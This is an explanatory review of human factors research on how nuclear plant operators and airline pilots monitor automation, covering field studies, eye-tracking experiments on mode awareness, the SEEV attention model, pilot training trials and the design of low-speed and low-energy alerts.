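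A suitable experiment would include both moments and count unnecessary interventions as well as missed ones. It would also have to let participants learn when the automation suits the situation. Loft, another commentator whom Skraaning and Jamieson quote, admits that most studies, including his own, do not do this. They present a fixed number of failures at random, so participants can learn only how often failures happen. In the aviation and defence settings Loft has observed, reliability depends on context, and people who know the automation well can predict when they will have to intervene.

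## How experienced operators decide what an indication means

Operators can predict when they will have to intervene only if they know what each reading means at that moment. In the 1990s, Mumaw, Roth, Vicente and Burns studied how nuclear control room operators work this out during normal operation, when there is no emergency to focus their attention on. They published their findings in *There is more to monitoring a nuclear power plant* (2000).

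### Picking out what matters in a noisy control room

Researchers already knew that monitoring in an emergency is selective and depends on what operators think is happening. Many assumed that normal operation was calmer, and that operators spent it waiting for a rare sign of trouble, like participants in experiments with planted faults. Roth's *Finishing the Interface Design* describes how a team examined this assumption by observing and interviewing operators at two Canadian plants. One control room had almost nothing but analogue instruments wired into its panels, while the other was newer and had slightly more computer-based equipment.

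The assumption was wrong in both control rooms. The background was rarely quiet enough for a subtle abnormality to stand out. The hard part for operators was picking out the findings that mattered from the noise and following them up. The team concluded that monitoring a plant is more like solving problems than keeping watch.

A Brazilian field study gives examples of this noise. Carvalho, Santos and Vidal (2008), in *Human System Interface Design and Operators Cognitive Strategies*, followed five crews for about 24 hours in total at a 1,350-megawatt plant, with cameras in the control room and recorders in the operators' pockets. They chose a planned shutdown and start-up because operators are busiest then, and they selected events in which the control room equipment caused trouble. Their cases therefore show how a reading can mislead, but not how often it does.

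In one case, technicians began testing instruments just after the reactor had shut down, and alarms filled the control room. The alarm system could not suppress alarms that did not apply to a plant in that state. Many were *nuisance alarms*, which are correct by their own rule but call for no action in the present context. The automation, which used the same signals as the alarms, began blocking important systems, including the one that removes heat from the reactor. The reactor operator said the crew did not know whether the tests or a real problem had caused the stoppages. The test procedure required a cold reactor, but the supervisor had followed the schedule, which put the tests straight after the shutdown. The supervisor stopped the tests after two hours, tried again later and gave up after another hour.

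Knowing about the tests gave the crew a likely explanation for the alarms but did not rule out a fault, because a real failure during the tests could have looked the same.

In another case, the meaning of a reading depended on the state of the plant. As the crew raised the reactor's power during start-up, one reading began to swing, once jumping from 12.5 to 28. The reactor operator stopped the power increase and phoned for advice. An instrument technician recognised the pattern. Very little water was flowing to the steam generators, and at such low flow small variations can produce false values. The technician suggested raising the power by 5 percent to increase the flow, and the supervisor agreed, although this would have seemed wrong to anyone who assumed the reading was accurate.

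Recent actions can also explain what the automation does. When a pump shut down, the pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose from 33 to 36 bar. The automation, which was set to respond at 34 bar, blocked one of the three circuits removing heat. This was normal behaviour, but the crew needed the circuit back. Operators from two shifts discussed whether to bypass the automatic block, which would have broken the rules, or to bring the pressure down with a water spray. One of them remembered lowering the pressure the last time this happened.

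An important change may also produce no alarm. During the start-up, a worker walking around the plant noticed a leak in an auxiliary tank. If the tank's level fell far enough, the reactor would shut down automatically. The tank had no alarm in the control room, and its only level indicator there was a paper chart on a side panel.

### How operators adapt the control room

Operators at the two Canadian plants dealt with the noise by finding ways to cut out meaningless changes, make important information easier to notice, and get information from the equipment that its designers had not planned to provide. Roth calls this "finishing the design". For example, an operator filling a tank might move an alarm setting so that the alarm sounds shortly before the tank is full. The alarm then serves as a reminder and a sign that the job is going as planned.

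According to *Control Room Monitoring of Process Conditions*, staff at Darlington, a Canadian nuclear plant, chose a standard set of displays for running steadily at full power. They had no standard set for periods when the plant was shut down. They had one for upsets but did not use it because it lacked the information they needed.

Some adaptations carry risks. The Brazilian crew wanted to silence the alarms during the tests, but they could do so only by reaching inside an equipment cabinet, which was against the rules. Carvalho and colleagues thought silencing them would clearly have helped, since the reactor had already shut down. But it might also have silenced a genuine alarm.

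Computer screens are easier to rearrange than wired panels, but operators have to know how. The two Canadian control rooms first studied were both older ones, according to *How do operators monitor a complex, dynamic work domain?* (Vicente, Roth and Mumaw, 2001), so the team also observed eleven operators for about 88 hours at a more modern plant. *More About Operator Monitoring under Normal Operations* reports that these operators actively kept their workload within what they could handle, and that the computer-based control room required them to know more about the interface. Research for the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, found evidence that finding and arranging displays can take operators' attention away from the plant.

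### Monitoring as sensemaking

Pilots also have to interpret readings in context. Mumaw and colleagues at NASA describe monitoring as *sensemaking*, meaning building and updating an understanding of the situation. They use the term *situation model* for the operator's current understanding of what is happening and what should happen next. A *mental model*, by contrast, is general knowledge of how something works. For example, a pilot's mental model of the autothrottle includes knowing that hold mode does not control airspeed. The situation model includes knowing that the autothrottle is in hold mode now and that the speed will therefore keep falling.

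Monitoring then runs in a cycle. The pilot finds a gap in the situation model and turns it into a question, then uses the model to decide where to look for the answer and what value to expect there. If the evidence matches this expectation, the pilot moves on to the next question. If it does not, the pilot has to decide whether the difference is ordinary variation, a deviation that needs correcting or a sign that the situation model is wrong. Any action that follows creates a new expectation to check.

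Suppose an airliner is cruising at 35,000 feet and has to cross a waypoint at 11,000 feet. Pilots allow roughly three nautical miles for every 1,000 feet of descent, so the pilot monitoring expects to start descending 72 nautical miles before the waypoint. The controller keeps the aircraft at 35,000 feet past that descent point.

Billman, Baron and Mumaw (2023), in *Cognitive Engineering in Training*, give an example of effective monitoring in which a pilot considers whether the aircraft will descend once the controller allows it. The mode annunciator shows a mode that holds altitude, so the aircraft will not descend. A skilled pilot recognises before the descent that someone will have to select the mode that follows the planned path, and tells the other pilot.

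The controller clears the descent 60 miles from the waypoint. A tailwind has raised the aircraft's speed over the ground to 480 knots, or 8 miles a minute, which leaves 7.5 minutes. The aircraft has to descend at

24,000 / 7.5 = 3,200 feet a minute.

After two minutes, then, it should be at 28,600 feet. The pilot checks, and the altimeter reads 31,000.

Ordinary variation might account for a few hundred feet, but not for 2,400. The pilot looks for a cause and sees on the annunciator that the automation has changed to *vertical speed* mode, in which it holds a set rate of descent, here 2,000 feet a minute. Pilots and airlines told Mumaw and colleagues that such changes can be hard to catch. Nothing has failed, and the aircraft is descending smoothly, as the crew wants, but at this rate it will cross the waypoint at 20,000 feet.

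The pilot had thought that the automation was following the planned path a little late. In fact it is holding a rate that has nothing to do with the waypoint, so waiting will not help. Suppose the aircraft can descend at 3,800 feet a minute with its speedbrakes out, panels on the wings that add drag. The crew can then wait no longer than 2.5 minutes from the start of the descent, because

2,000 × 2.5 + 3,800 × 5 = 24,000 feet.

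The pilot checked half a minute before this limit. If the crew changes the rate at once, the aircraft should pass 27,200 feet a minute later, and the pilot can check that too. If the pilot had checked after three minutes instead, the crew could only have told the controller that they would miss the restriction.

The example leaves out the time the aircraft takes to change its rate of descent. It also depends on the pilot asking the right question, but crews under pressure may pursue a different one. On Turkish Airlines 1951, the pilots received two contradictory messages, one that the speedbrakes were armed and one not to arm them. According to Mumaw and colleagues, the pilots were trying to resolve the contradiction and finish their landing checklist while the speed fell below its target.

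### When the operator's knowledge is incomplete

In the invented descent, the pilot could reinterpret the altimeter reading because they knew what vertical speed mode does. The questionnaire study by Mauro and colleagues suggests that many airline pilots lack this kind of knowledge for some common events. Of the 202 pilots who took part, 178 gave usable responses. The researchers asked about the missing turn after takeoff, the missed altitude and three other events. They put each of those other three to 89 pilots.

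| Event | What explains it | Gave only acceptable explanations | Gave none |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aircraft flies through the *localizer*, a radio beam along the runway's centreline, and turns back to it from the other side | It met the beam too fast, too close in or at too sharp an angle to turn in time | 83% | 9% |
| The controller changes the runway, the pilot enters the change correctly, and the aircraft carries on along its old heading | The change left a gap in the stored flight plan | 29% | 58% |
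| The pilot programs the descent properly, but the aircraft misses an altitude restriction | The flight computer's calculations depend on the aircraft's position, height and speed | 21% | 61% |

A pilot who has overshot the localizer by hand can understand why an autopilot overshoots it, since both face the same limits on how tightly the aircraft can turn. The other two events have no counterpart in manual flying. To understand them, pilots have to know how the flight computer stores and uses its data, and the cockpit shows little of this.

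The runway change is particularly confusing because it often works. If the pilot enters the new runway before the aircraft reaches a point shared by both approaches, the gap does not cause the problem. A pilot who does not know this will see the same entry work on some flights and fail on others.

Experience made no reliable difference here either, although the captains averaged about 9,400 hours in automated aircraft and the first officers about 2,100. Fewer than 5 percent of the pilots rated their knowledge of automation as small or very small, so few seemed aware of a problem. Still, explaining an event on paper is different from handling it in the air. A pilot who cannot explain why the aircraft missed the new approach may notice the miss immediately and turn the aircraft by hand.

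Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, searched the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a US collection of reports from pilots and others, for automation-related events on airline flights in 2012. Of the 558 reports they found, 234 described automation surprises. In 64 percent of these, the aircraft's speed or position changed substantially before the crew noticed. More than half of the surprises happened during arrival and approach, and 13 percent during cruise.

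Trippe and Mauro could identify what triggered the surprise in 213 cases. In 66 percent of them, the trigger was the pilots' own actions, but the pilots were usually responding to something else. In about half of those cases, they were trying to follow an instruction from air traffic control. Typically, the controller changed the route, the pilot made a mistake entering the change, and the aircraft later turned the wrong way. The automation was following the route the pilot had entered. By then, some time had passed since the mistake, and the crew expected the aircraft to follow the route they thought they had entered.

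The crew usually noticed the problem first, but when the aircraft strayed sideways from its route, air traffic control noticed first in 63 percent of cases. Controllers compare an aircraft's track with the route they assigned, but a crew that has entered the wrong route may see the aircraft following it perfectly.

Once crews had noticed a problem, they did not always need to take over by hand, because correcting a wrong entry can be enough. In 55 percent of the cases where Trippe and Mauro could tell how pilots recovered, the pilots used automation, often at the same level as before.

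These figures do not measure how often automation surprises pilots, because crews choose what to report and may never learn of a mistake that had no consequences. Trippe and Mauro also had to infer some of the causes from the pilots' accounts.

### Can training close the gap?

Experienced pilots have learned much of what they know about monitoring on the job. Billman, Baron and Mumaw interviewed a dozen of them about descents, and the pilots said that nobody had trained them in the skills they described. Some of these skills were general, such as telling the other pilot what to expect next, while others applied to a single place or flight. One pilot flying into New York's Kennedy airport at night looked for the red lights of traffic on the Long Island Expressway. Another, who had forgotten to turn off the landing lights on the previous flight, asked a colleague to check them. The interviewers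 had chosen pilots who were good at describing their own thinking, but they could not watch the pilots fly, so the interviews show only what expert pilots believe they do.

NASA researchers then tested whether an hour's training could teach some of this. Billman, Mumaw and colleagues (2021), in *The Effects of Training and Flight Director Use on Pilot Monitoring Performance*, recruited 19 first officers from a US airline, most of them in their first five years there. Each pilot monitored four descents in a Boeing 737 simulator, two before the training and two after. The captain, who was secretly part of the research team, made planned mistakes and left the participant to notice problems.

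The descents contained 15 test events. In some, air traffic control kept the aircraft high or shortened its route. In others, the captain chose an unsuitable mode or asked for the flaps at too high a speed. The researchers scored each response from 1 (clearly unacceptable) to 4 (ideal).

Pilots had the most trouble with an event in which nothing changed. The captain left the automation in its vertical navigation mode when the situation called for a different one, and only 5 of the 16 pilots with a usable score dealt with this successfully. In another event, the captain switched to *level change*, a mode much like the flight level change mode on Asiana 214, when it did not suit the descent. Half of the pilots handled that well. When the captain forgot to arm the approach mode, all 18 pilots responded adequately, perhaps because arming it is a routine step they expected to see.

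During the training, pilots learned the sensemaking cycle and applied it to the descents they had just flown. They also watched a recording of another pilot on the same route and described what that pilot should have been monitoring. Their average score rose from 2.80 before the training to 3.23 after it, a statistically significant improvement. Thirteen pilots did better, five did worse and one stayed the same.

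The improvement was uneven. One group flew to Washington Dulles before the training and to Las Vegas after it, while the other group did the reverse. Arranging the average scores by airport makes the difference clear.

| Events | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Dulles | 2.51 | 3.28 |
| Las Vegas | 3.17 | 3.19 |

Almost all the gain is on the Dulles events, which were harder. But each row compares different pilots, so if the group that started with Dulles was weaker, the gain would look too large in the first row and too small in the second. Either way, the average gain across the two rows is about 0.4 points. The apparent difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

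A larger problem is that the study had no control group. The pilots might have improved from practising in the simulator, or because they had learned not to trust this captain. The researchers acknowledge both possibilities. They also acknowledge that they tested the pilots straight after the training, so the benefit may not last. The pilots who did worst at first improved most, but some of that would happen by chance, since a pilot who has an unlucky first session usually does better in the next.

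Several other comparisons showed no effect. Pilots who dealt with an event successfully took an average of 97 seconds after the training, about the same as the 103 seconds before it. More experienced pilots did no better in the first session, and if anything slightly worse.

The researchers also switched the participant's flight director off for two of the four descents. They expected pilots without its guidance to look around the cockpit more widely on final approach, but eye tracking did not support this. The average score was 3.02 with the flight director on and 3.05 with it off. This comparison is weak evidence because none of the scored events took place on final approach.

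Billman, Baron and Mumaw have since built an online course in which pilots practise asking questions about where the aircraft will be, but they had not tested it in a simulator when they published it. Mauro and colleagues propose teaching pilots more about the automation itself. For every mode, pilots would learn what it controls, what data it uses, what its target is and what it does when it reaches the target or fails to. On Asiana 214, the pilot flying did not know what hold mode controlled. Current training often covers only the steps of set procedures, which helps little when the automation does something the procedures leave out.

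The two kinds of training address different weaknesses, since a pilot may know every mode but not think to check which one is active, or may check without knowing what the active mode implies. The NASA experiment dealt mainly with the habit of checking. None of these studies measured whether deeper knowledge of the modes leads pilots to intervene sooner.

Even a pilot with both can only work with the information available. Pilots can learn the height below which the autopilot will not turn after takeoff, if that height is fixed. The height at which the autopilot switches to altitude capture mode varies with how fast the aircraft is climbing. Pilots can learn that the switch will happen, but they need the cockpit to show them when, and Mauro and colleagues found that only some cockpits do.

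## What operators look at and what they miss

Pilots often miss a mode change even when the cockpit shows it. On Boeing displays, a green box appears briefly around a mode that has just become active, but Boeing research quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation (2008) indicated that pilots miss 30 to 40 percent of these changes.

Pilots can't look at everything, so they look where they expect to learn something. During a descent the altitude changes constantly, so it makes sense to check the altimeter every few seconds. The mode annunciator, however, may show the same words for many minutes. Pilots have a reason to look at it after pressing a mode button, because the new mode should appear there, but not when the automation changes mode on its own. This habit is efficient in routine work, but it means that pilots notice unrequested changes only by chance.

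### A formula for where people look

Researchers have tried since the 1960s to predict where a person monitoring a set of instruments will look. The early models relied mainly on how fast each reading changes, which predicted fairly well how often people looked at it. Wickens, a psychologist, later proposed a model with four factors, called SEEV after their initials: salience, effort, expectancy and value. Researchers usually write it as

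P(A) = s·S − ef·EF + ex·EX + v·V

where

- P(A) is how strongly an area A, such as one instrument, attracts the next glance;
- S is salience, or how much the area stands out, for instance through colour or flashing;
- EF is the effort of moving one's attention there, which counts against looking;
- EX is expectancy, or how often the person expects to find something new there;
- V is value, or how much the information matters to the task;
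- s, ef, ex and v are weights that set how much each factor counts.

Some versions multiply expectancy by value instead of adding them.

An example with invented scores from 0 to 3 and all weights set to 1 shows what the model implies for the mode annunciator.

| Mode change | S | EF | EX | V | P(A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pilot has just selected the mode | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| The automation changes mode unexpectedly | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

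The chance that the pilot's next glance goes to the annunciator is its score divided by the total for all instruments. If the other instruments' scores add up to 15, that chance is 5/20, or 25 percent, for the expected change and 2/17, or about 12 percent, for the unexpected one. The chance that the pilot doesn't look at the annunciator in ten glances is (15/20)¹⁰ ≈ 6 percent for the expected change and (15/17)¹⁰ ≈ 29 percent for the unexpected one. Once the green box disappears, S drops to 0 and the chance per glance falls to 1/16, or about 6 percent.

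A pilot who has just read the altimeter will probably look somewhere else next, so real glances are not independent random draws, as they are in the example. The example also gives both mode changes the same value, which is optimistic. A pilot who believes that the autothrottle is holding the speed sees little reason to check its mode, so the annunciator can seem least worth checking when that belief is wrong.

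Mumaw and colleagues criticise the model on similar grounds. They accept that it predicts glances fairly accurately, but say it explains little about where value comes from. In an airliner, the readings that change fastest are mostly directly in front of the pilot, so expectancy and effort favour the same instruments, and salience varies little. Value is the only one of the four factors that training can change, because it alone depends on what the pilot understands.

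### How often pilots look at mode changes

In a 2006 study by Björklund, Alfredson and Dekker, twelve professional pilots flew for an hour from Amsterdam to London in a Boeing 737 simulator while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft* (Sarter, 2024), a review for the US Federal Aviation Administration, summarises the results. The automation changed mode 418 times, or about 35 times a flight. Pilots triggered 247 of these changes and the automation triggered the other 171.

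The pilots looked at the annunciator within 10 seconds of 47 percent of the changes, and between 10 and 20 seconds after another 13 percent. They never looked at it after the remaining 40 percent. Whether a pilot or the automation had triggered the change made no significant difference.

That last result does not fit a simple reading of SEEV, in which pilots should check their own selections more often. One possible reason is that pilots also expect many automatic changes, such as the one that levels the aircraft off at the altitude they have set, and this expectation can draw their attention to the annunciator. Another is that pilots who have just pressed a button may feel too sure of the result to check it. In a later study, Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens also found that pilots frequently failed to verify modes they had selected themselves.

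Two pilots should catch more than one. In the Björklund study, the pilot flying checked 56 percent of the changes and the other pilot 65 percent. These rates average about 60 percent, which suggests that the 40 percent is what a single pilot missed. If the two pilots missed changes independently of each other, both would miss

0.44 × 0.35 ≈ 0.15,

or 15 percent. If they tended to look at the same things at the same time, both could miss as many as 35 percent.

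There is some evidence that two pilots tend to monitor the same instruments at the same time. In *Concurrent pilot instrument monitoring in the automated multi-crew airline cockpit* (Jarvis, 2017), 17 Boeing 737 crews flew approaches, half by hand and half on autopilot. With the autopilot on, both pilots looked less at the display of the aircraft's pitch and bank and more at the one showing its heading and course. Jarvis suggests that such parallel monitoring may explain some accidents that investigators have attributed to "inadequate" monitoring. According to Sarter's review, two pilots' glances complement each other during takeoff and go-arounds but are nearly identical during approaches.

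Pilots can call out each mode change to tell the rest of the crew, but this helps only if one of them has looked. Björklund and colleagues found that crews tracked the autopilot in various ways and relied little on the annunciator.

Other studies have measured how much of the time pilots look at the mode display. Huettig and colleagues put the figure at 4.7 percent for pilots in an Airbus A340 simulator. Dill and Young tracked where both pilots looked in ten crews at NASA, and found that at least one pilot in a crew was looking at the display for about 12 percent of the flight. The crews flew approaches with equipment failures, bad weather and unexpected instructions, which may have given them more reason to check.

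### Looking, noticing and understanding

The study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens also examined what pilots took in when they did look. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes its design. Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines, all of whom flew only the Boeing 747-400, flew a one-hour simulated flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles. A researcher acted as the other pilot. The researchers recorded eye movements and actions, then tested how well each pilot understood the automation.

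Sarter reports that the pilots spent 2.5 percent of the time looking at the mode annunciator. Their glances at it lasted 0.4 seconds on average, compared with 0.6 seconds for the other instruments on the same display.

Three times during the flight, the researchers made the annunciator show a mode that did not belong in that situation. Each time, 10 to 12 of the 20 pilots looked at it, but only one pilot, on one occasion, noticed that the mode was wrong.

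This was a hard test because the false modes did not affect how the aircraft flew, so a pilot who judged the automation by airspeed and altitude would have seen nothing wrong. Real mode problems can begin the same way. On Asiana 214, the thrust was about right at first, and the annunciator was the clearest sign that nothing was controlling the speed.

Another event in the study did have consequences. During the cruise, the pilots received a new cruising altitude and entered it into the flight computer. As designed, the automation then changed to a mode called VNAV ALT, in which the aircraft does not start descending at the planned point unless the pilot takes an extra step. Mumaw and Billman report in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* that four of the 20 pilots corrected the mode in time. Nine others looked at it but did nothing, which leaves seven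 who neither looked nor acted. Many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and did not understand why.

A pilot can miss the need to act on a mode in three ways.

| What goes wrong | Example | How researchers can recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Not looking | The pilot never checks the annunciator before the descent is due. | The eye tracker records no glance at it. |
| Looking without noticing | The pilot's eyes rest on "VNAV ALT", but the pilot does not register which mode it is. | Asked straight afterwards, the pilot cannot name the active mode. |
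| Noticing without seeing that action is needed | The pilot knows that VNAV ALT is active but not that it will keep the aircraft at its cruising altitude. | The pilot names the mode but wrongly predicts that the aircraft will descend. |

Eye tracking can identify only the first of these. The nine pilots who looked and did nothing may not have registered the mode or may not have understood it, and their eye movements cannot show which. Mumaw and Billman therefore recommend combining eye tracking with other evidence, such as what pilots say, what they do and what they know about each mode. They consider the best evidence to be the right action at the right time, because a pilot who takes it has probably noticed the mode and understood it.

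Diez and colleagues tested memory more directly by interrupting five Boeing 777 pilots six times during simulated flights and asking what the instruments had been showing. The pilots remembered altitude, airspeed and engine power quite accurately. They could say whether some mode was engaged, but often not which one. They tended to have looked 0.2 to 0.3 seconds longer at the readings they later remembered, a large difference when a typical glance at the annunciator lasts 0.4 seconds. With only five pilots, this is weak evidence that the glances were too short.

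Expectation can also affect what people see where they are looking. In an experiment by Simons and Chabris, people followed one element of the action in a video, and almost half failed to notice someone in a gorilla suit walking through the scene. Psychologists call this *inattentional blindness*. Mumaw and colleagues see something similar in the crash of Spanair flight 5022, whose crew went through the appropriate checklist but took off without noticing that the flaps were not extended. Casner and Schooler found that pilots' minds also sometimes wander while their eyes are on the instruments.

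Eye-tracking data can also understate what pilots notice, because they notice some things without looking straight at them. A pilot can detect movement at the edge of vision, such as a fast-changing airspeed scale or the other pilot reaching for a lever. A mode name is much harder to take in this way because the pilot has to read it.

A more noticeable signal could help the seven pilots who never looked at VNAV ALT, but it wouldn't help a pilot who read the words without knowing what they meant for the descent. That pilot needs to know more about the mode or have a display that shows its effect.

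### Detecting a problem that builds slowly

Pilots can also detect trouble by feel, especially when flying by hand. Van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues at Delft University of Technology tested whether this helps them detect problems faster in *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight* (2025). Twenty airline and commercial pilots flew a model of a Piper Seneca, a small twin-propeller aircraft, in a simulator that moves. Each pilot met two slowly developing problems, once on autopilot and once flying by hand. In one, the left engine lost all its power over 60 seconds. In the other, ice built up and reduced the effect of the elevators, so the nose tended to rise until the aircraft stalled.

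The researchers told the pilots that the purpose was to judge how realistic the simulator was. They mixed in four other flights, two of them without any problem, and varied the order. The pilots thought aloud, and the researchers timed how long each took to say that something was wrong.

| Problem | Flown by | Average time to detect it | Pilots who noticed only when the aircraft began to stall |
|---|---|---|---|
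| Engine failure | Autopilot | 20.4 seconds | None |
| Engine failure | Hand | 20.8 seconds | None |
| Icing | Autopilot | 77.7 seconds | 8 of 20 |
| Icing | Hand | 69.8 seconds | 2 of 20 |

Every pilot eventually detected every problem. Pilots flying by hand detected the engine failure no faster or slower than those on autopilot, but they used different cues. On autopilot, 13 pilots first noticed a falling engine gauge, while 13 flying by hand first noticed the aircraft rolling and turning and the need to correct it. This fits Rouse's suggestion that manual control helps when it supplies cues, while automation leaves more attention free for the instruments.

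No instrument clearly showed the icing. On autopilot, the main sign was the control column, which moved slowly forward as the autopilot held the nose down. The autopilot was camouflaging the problem, as Bainbridge described, but here the pilots could see or feel it working. Twelve pilots detected the icing from the column's movement. Only two of the 13 pilots with their hands on the column noticed nothing until the stall, compared with six of the seven with their hands off it. Those with their hands on it were 23 seconds faster on average. The researchers had not assigned pilots to hold the column, so those who did may have been more attentive anyway.

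In the icing flights, pilots had an average advantage of about eight seconds when they flew by hand, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Two pilots flying by hand still noticed nothing until the stall. Although hands-on control gave them a cue, they seem to have corrected the rising nose repeatedly without realising it.

Several things limit how far the experiment's results apply to airliners. The pilots were unfamiliar with the cockpit, which probably made the problems harder to spot, but being in a simulator probably made them more alert than usual. In a jet airliner, an engine failure or an approaching stall would also set off an alert. More importantly, as in the older experiments with planted faults, the pilots did not have to recognise that normally working automation was doing the wrong thing. They did not have to identify the cause either, and only six named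 icing as a plausible one. Others suspected a jammed elevator or shifted cargo.

### Why telling people to scan better does little

Mumaw and colleagues reviewed the eye-tracking research on airline pilots for NASA, looking for a characteristic pattern in skilled pilots' eye movements that instructors could teach. They concluded that the research had not described monitoring expertise. Researchers have found a few recognisable patterns among the basic flight instruments when pilots fly an approach by hand, but no meaningful one for the whole cockpit.

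Studies that compare better and worse performers have found opposite results. Lefrancois and colleagues had 20 Airbus A320 pilots fly an approach by hand, and the four most accurate pilots spent more time than the others looking at the aircraft's attitude. Reynal and colleagues had ten Boeing 737 pilots fly an automated approach that the researchers had made unstable, so that the pilots should have gone around. The five who wrongly continued looked at the attitude more than the other five.

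Differences between the tasks may explain the contradiction. Pilots flying by hand need the attitude display to control the aircraft, while pilots deciding whether an automated approach is still safe need information from elsewhere. Those who went around spent more time on the navigation display. If the best place to look depends on the decision, a fixed scanning pattern will not help much. Even within the same study, some pilots spend at least twice as long on an instrument as others.

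Results from the first officers in NASA's training experiment support this interpretation. In *Eye-Tracking Analysis from a Flight-Director-Use and Pilot-Monitoring Study*, Zaal, Lombaerts and colleagues (2021) analysed where those pilots looked during four challenges. Two involved meeting a restriction at a waypoint, and two involved extending the flaps at the right time. Pilots who succeeded looked more at the display with the most relevant information for that challenge. Those who failed showed no clear change in where they looked from one challenge to the next. The successful pilots seem to have known what they needed to find out, which is how the sensemaking model describes monitoring. Alternatively, looking at the right display may have first made them aware of the challenge.

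Telling pilots to stay vigilant is no more promising. Mumaw and colleagues at NASA conclude that "exhortations to remain vigilant will not be effective". They cite research in which people got worse at a task requiring sustained attention within 15 minutes, even without interruptions. Pilots may be on duty for up to 14 hours, and they also have to handle radio calls, checklists and changes to the flight plan.

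They recommend managing tasks so that attention is available when it matters. Mumaw and Billman note that an industry analysis examined 18 events in which crews lost track of what their aircraft was doing, and in all of them attention had moved away from the flight path beforehand. Sometimes crews chose to turn to something else, such as paperwork. A crew can finish such work before the descent begins. Casner and Schooler's findings suggest that pilots can keep their minds from wandering for a short period they know is important.

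For the pilots in VNAV ALT, a reminder to watch the modes would have been less useful than advice to check, shortly before the planned descent, whether the active mode would start it. Pilots can plan that check because they know when the descent is due, but other changes, such as an autothrottle disengaging in a turn, might come at any time. Pilots will catch those in time only if they happen to look or something draws their attention to them.

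## Why alarms often mark the wrong moment

Designers usually use alarms to alert operators to problems. The simplest kind compares one reading with a fixed limit, or *threshold*, and sounds when the reading crosses it. For example, a low-speed alarm set at 114 knots sounds whenever the measured airspeed drops below 114, regardless of what speed the crew has selected, whether the aircraft is landing, or whether the autothrottle is about to add thrust.

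An alarm that sounds when a reading crosses a threshold makes two kinds of error while the automation is working normally. It can sound when nobody needs to act, because a reading beyond the threshold may be harmless in context. It can also sound too late, because normal behaviour can lead towards trouble before the reading crosses the threshold. On Asiana 214, for example, the autothrottle had been in hold mode for about a minute before the caution alert sounded.

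Moving an alarm's threshold to reduce misses increases false alerts, and vice versa. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* describes this using signal detection theory, which distinguishes an alerting system's *sensitivity* from its threshold. Sensitivity is how well the system tells events from non-events, while the threshold determines whether its mistakes are mostly misses or mostly false alerts. To reduce both, a designer has to improve the sensitivity, which usually means using more information than a single reading provides.

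### Low-speed alerts in airliners

In 2010, after several loss-of-control accidents and incidents, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked an advisory committee how new airliners should alert crews to low speed (Federal Register, 2010). It asked how much time a crew needs to avoid a stall warning, what would make the alert instantly recognisable, and how designers could minimise nuisance alerts. It also asked whether the alert could work in every phase of flight, in icing, and with the aircraft flown either by hand or on autopilot.

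The committee passed the task to its Avionics Systems Harmonization Working Group, whose members came from manufacturers and regulators. In its 2011 report, the group found no accepted method for working out how early an alert has to come. It mentioned one manufacturer's proposal, which assumes the aircraft is losing about 1 knot a second. Under that proposal, the alert should come early enough for the pilot to take one second to recognise it when flying by hand, or three seconds on autopilot, and still recover before the stick shaker starts.

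That rate is realistic, since Asiana 214 slowed about as fast, but the recognition times look optimistic. The group itself warned that fatigue, confusion, workload and competing alerts slow crews down, and that systems in service typically don't account for how slowly an engine responds after a long time at idle.

Boeing commented that designers don't set the alert earlier because normal flying speeds are only a little above the minimum speeds. They set the alert further below normal speeds to avoid nuisance alerts, which leaves the crew less time. Under the FAA's definition, a nuisance alert occurs when the system is working as designed, so it is itself a case of normally working automation doing the wrong thing for the situation.

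The group listed several ways to reduce nuisance alerts. Designers can move the threshold, let it vary with conditions, use a different measurement, combine several measurements or switch the alert off in certain situations. A threshold that varies has a clear advantage over a fixed airspeed, because the stalling speed itself varies. In a level turn it rises in proportion to √(1/cos φ), where φ is the bank angle. An aircraft that stalls at 110 knots with its wings level stalls in a 30-degree bank at

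110 × √(1/cos 30°) ≈ 118 knots.

If an aircraft is flying at 143 knots and its stalling speed rises from 110 knots to 118, its margin above a stall shrinks from 33 knots to 25 without any change in airspeed. Ice on the wings is one thing that can raise the stalling speed.

The group wanted the alert to judge only how the aircraft is moving, independently of the equipment that controls it. An alert that relied on the autothrottle could fail with it. But an independent alert can't take into account whether the autothrottle is going to restore the speed, which is the most useful piece of context. It has to wait until the aircraft's movement shows that the autothrottle will not.

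AIN's *FAA Seeks Comments on Low-Speed Alerting Design Updates* (2014) reported that the FAA now considered the alerts on some aircraft inadequate, even though those aircraft met the standards in force when regulators certified them.

### Slow and close to the ground

The low-speed alert on Asiana 214 came too late to help. A NASA paper on alert timing quotes the NTSB's finding that a warning "still would have occurred about 11 seconds before impact", and that the crew would have needed some of that time to act. An alert set at 130 knots instead of 114 would have sounded about 15 seconds earlier.

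After the accident, the NTSB recommended that specialists design requirements for "context-dependent" alerts. The resulting report, the Avionics Systems Harmonization Working Group's *Low Energy Alerting* (2021), defines low energy as a combination of airspeed, height and thrust that is too low, or becoming too low, and may make the flight unsafe unless someone corrects it. The group proposed that new airliner designs have a timely alert for this condition in any normal landing configuration, whether the pilots are flying by hand or on autopilot. Under the existing rules, the first alert a manufacturer must provide in manual flight may be the stall warning.

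At 500 feet, Asiana 214 was exactly at its target speed, so an alarm set for any lower speed would not have sounded then. An alarm that also used thrust and the rate of slowing could have sounded. But it might also sound on an ordinary approach when the pilot is just about to add thrust, so its value would depend on how often that happens.

The group's draft guidance would have manufacturers check for both late and needless alerts. They would confirm that the alert comes early enough when the aircraft slows with its engines at idle, both wings-level and turning, and with speedbrakes in and out. They would also check how often it sounds needlessly in light to moderate winds, gusts and turbulence, and in a typical turn onto the localizer. The alert might be switched off very close to the ground, where idle thrust is normal, and during takeoffs and go-arounds.

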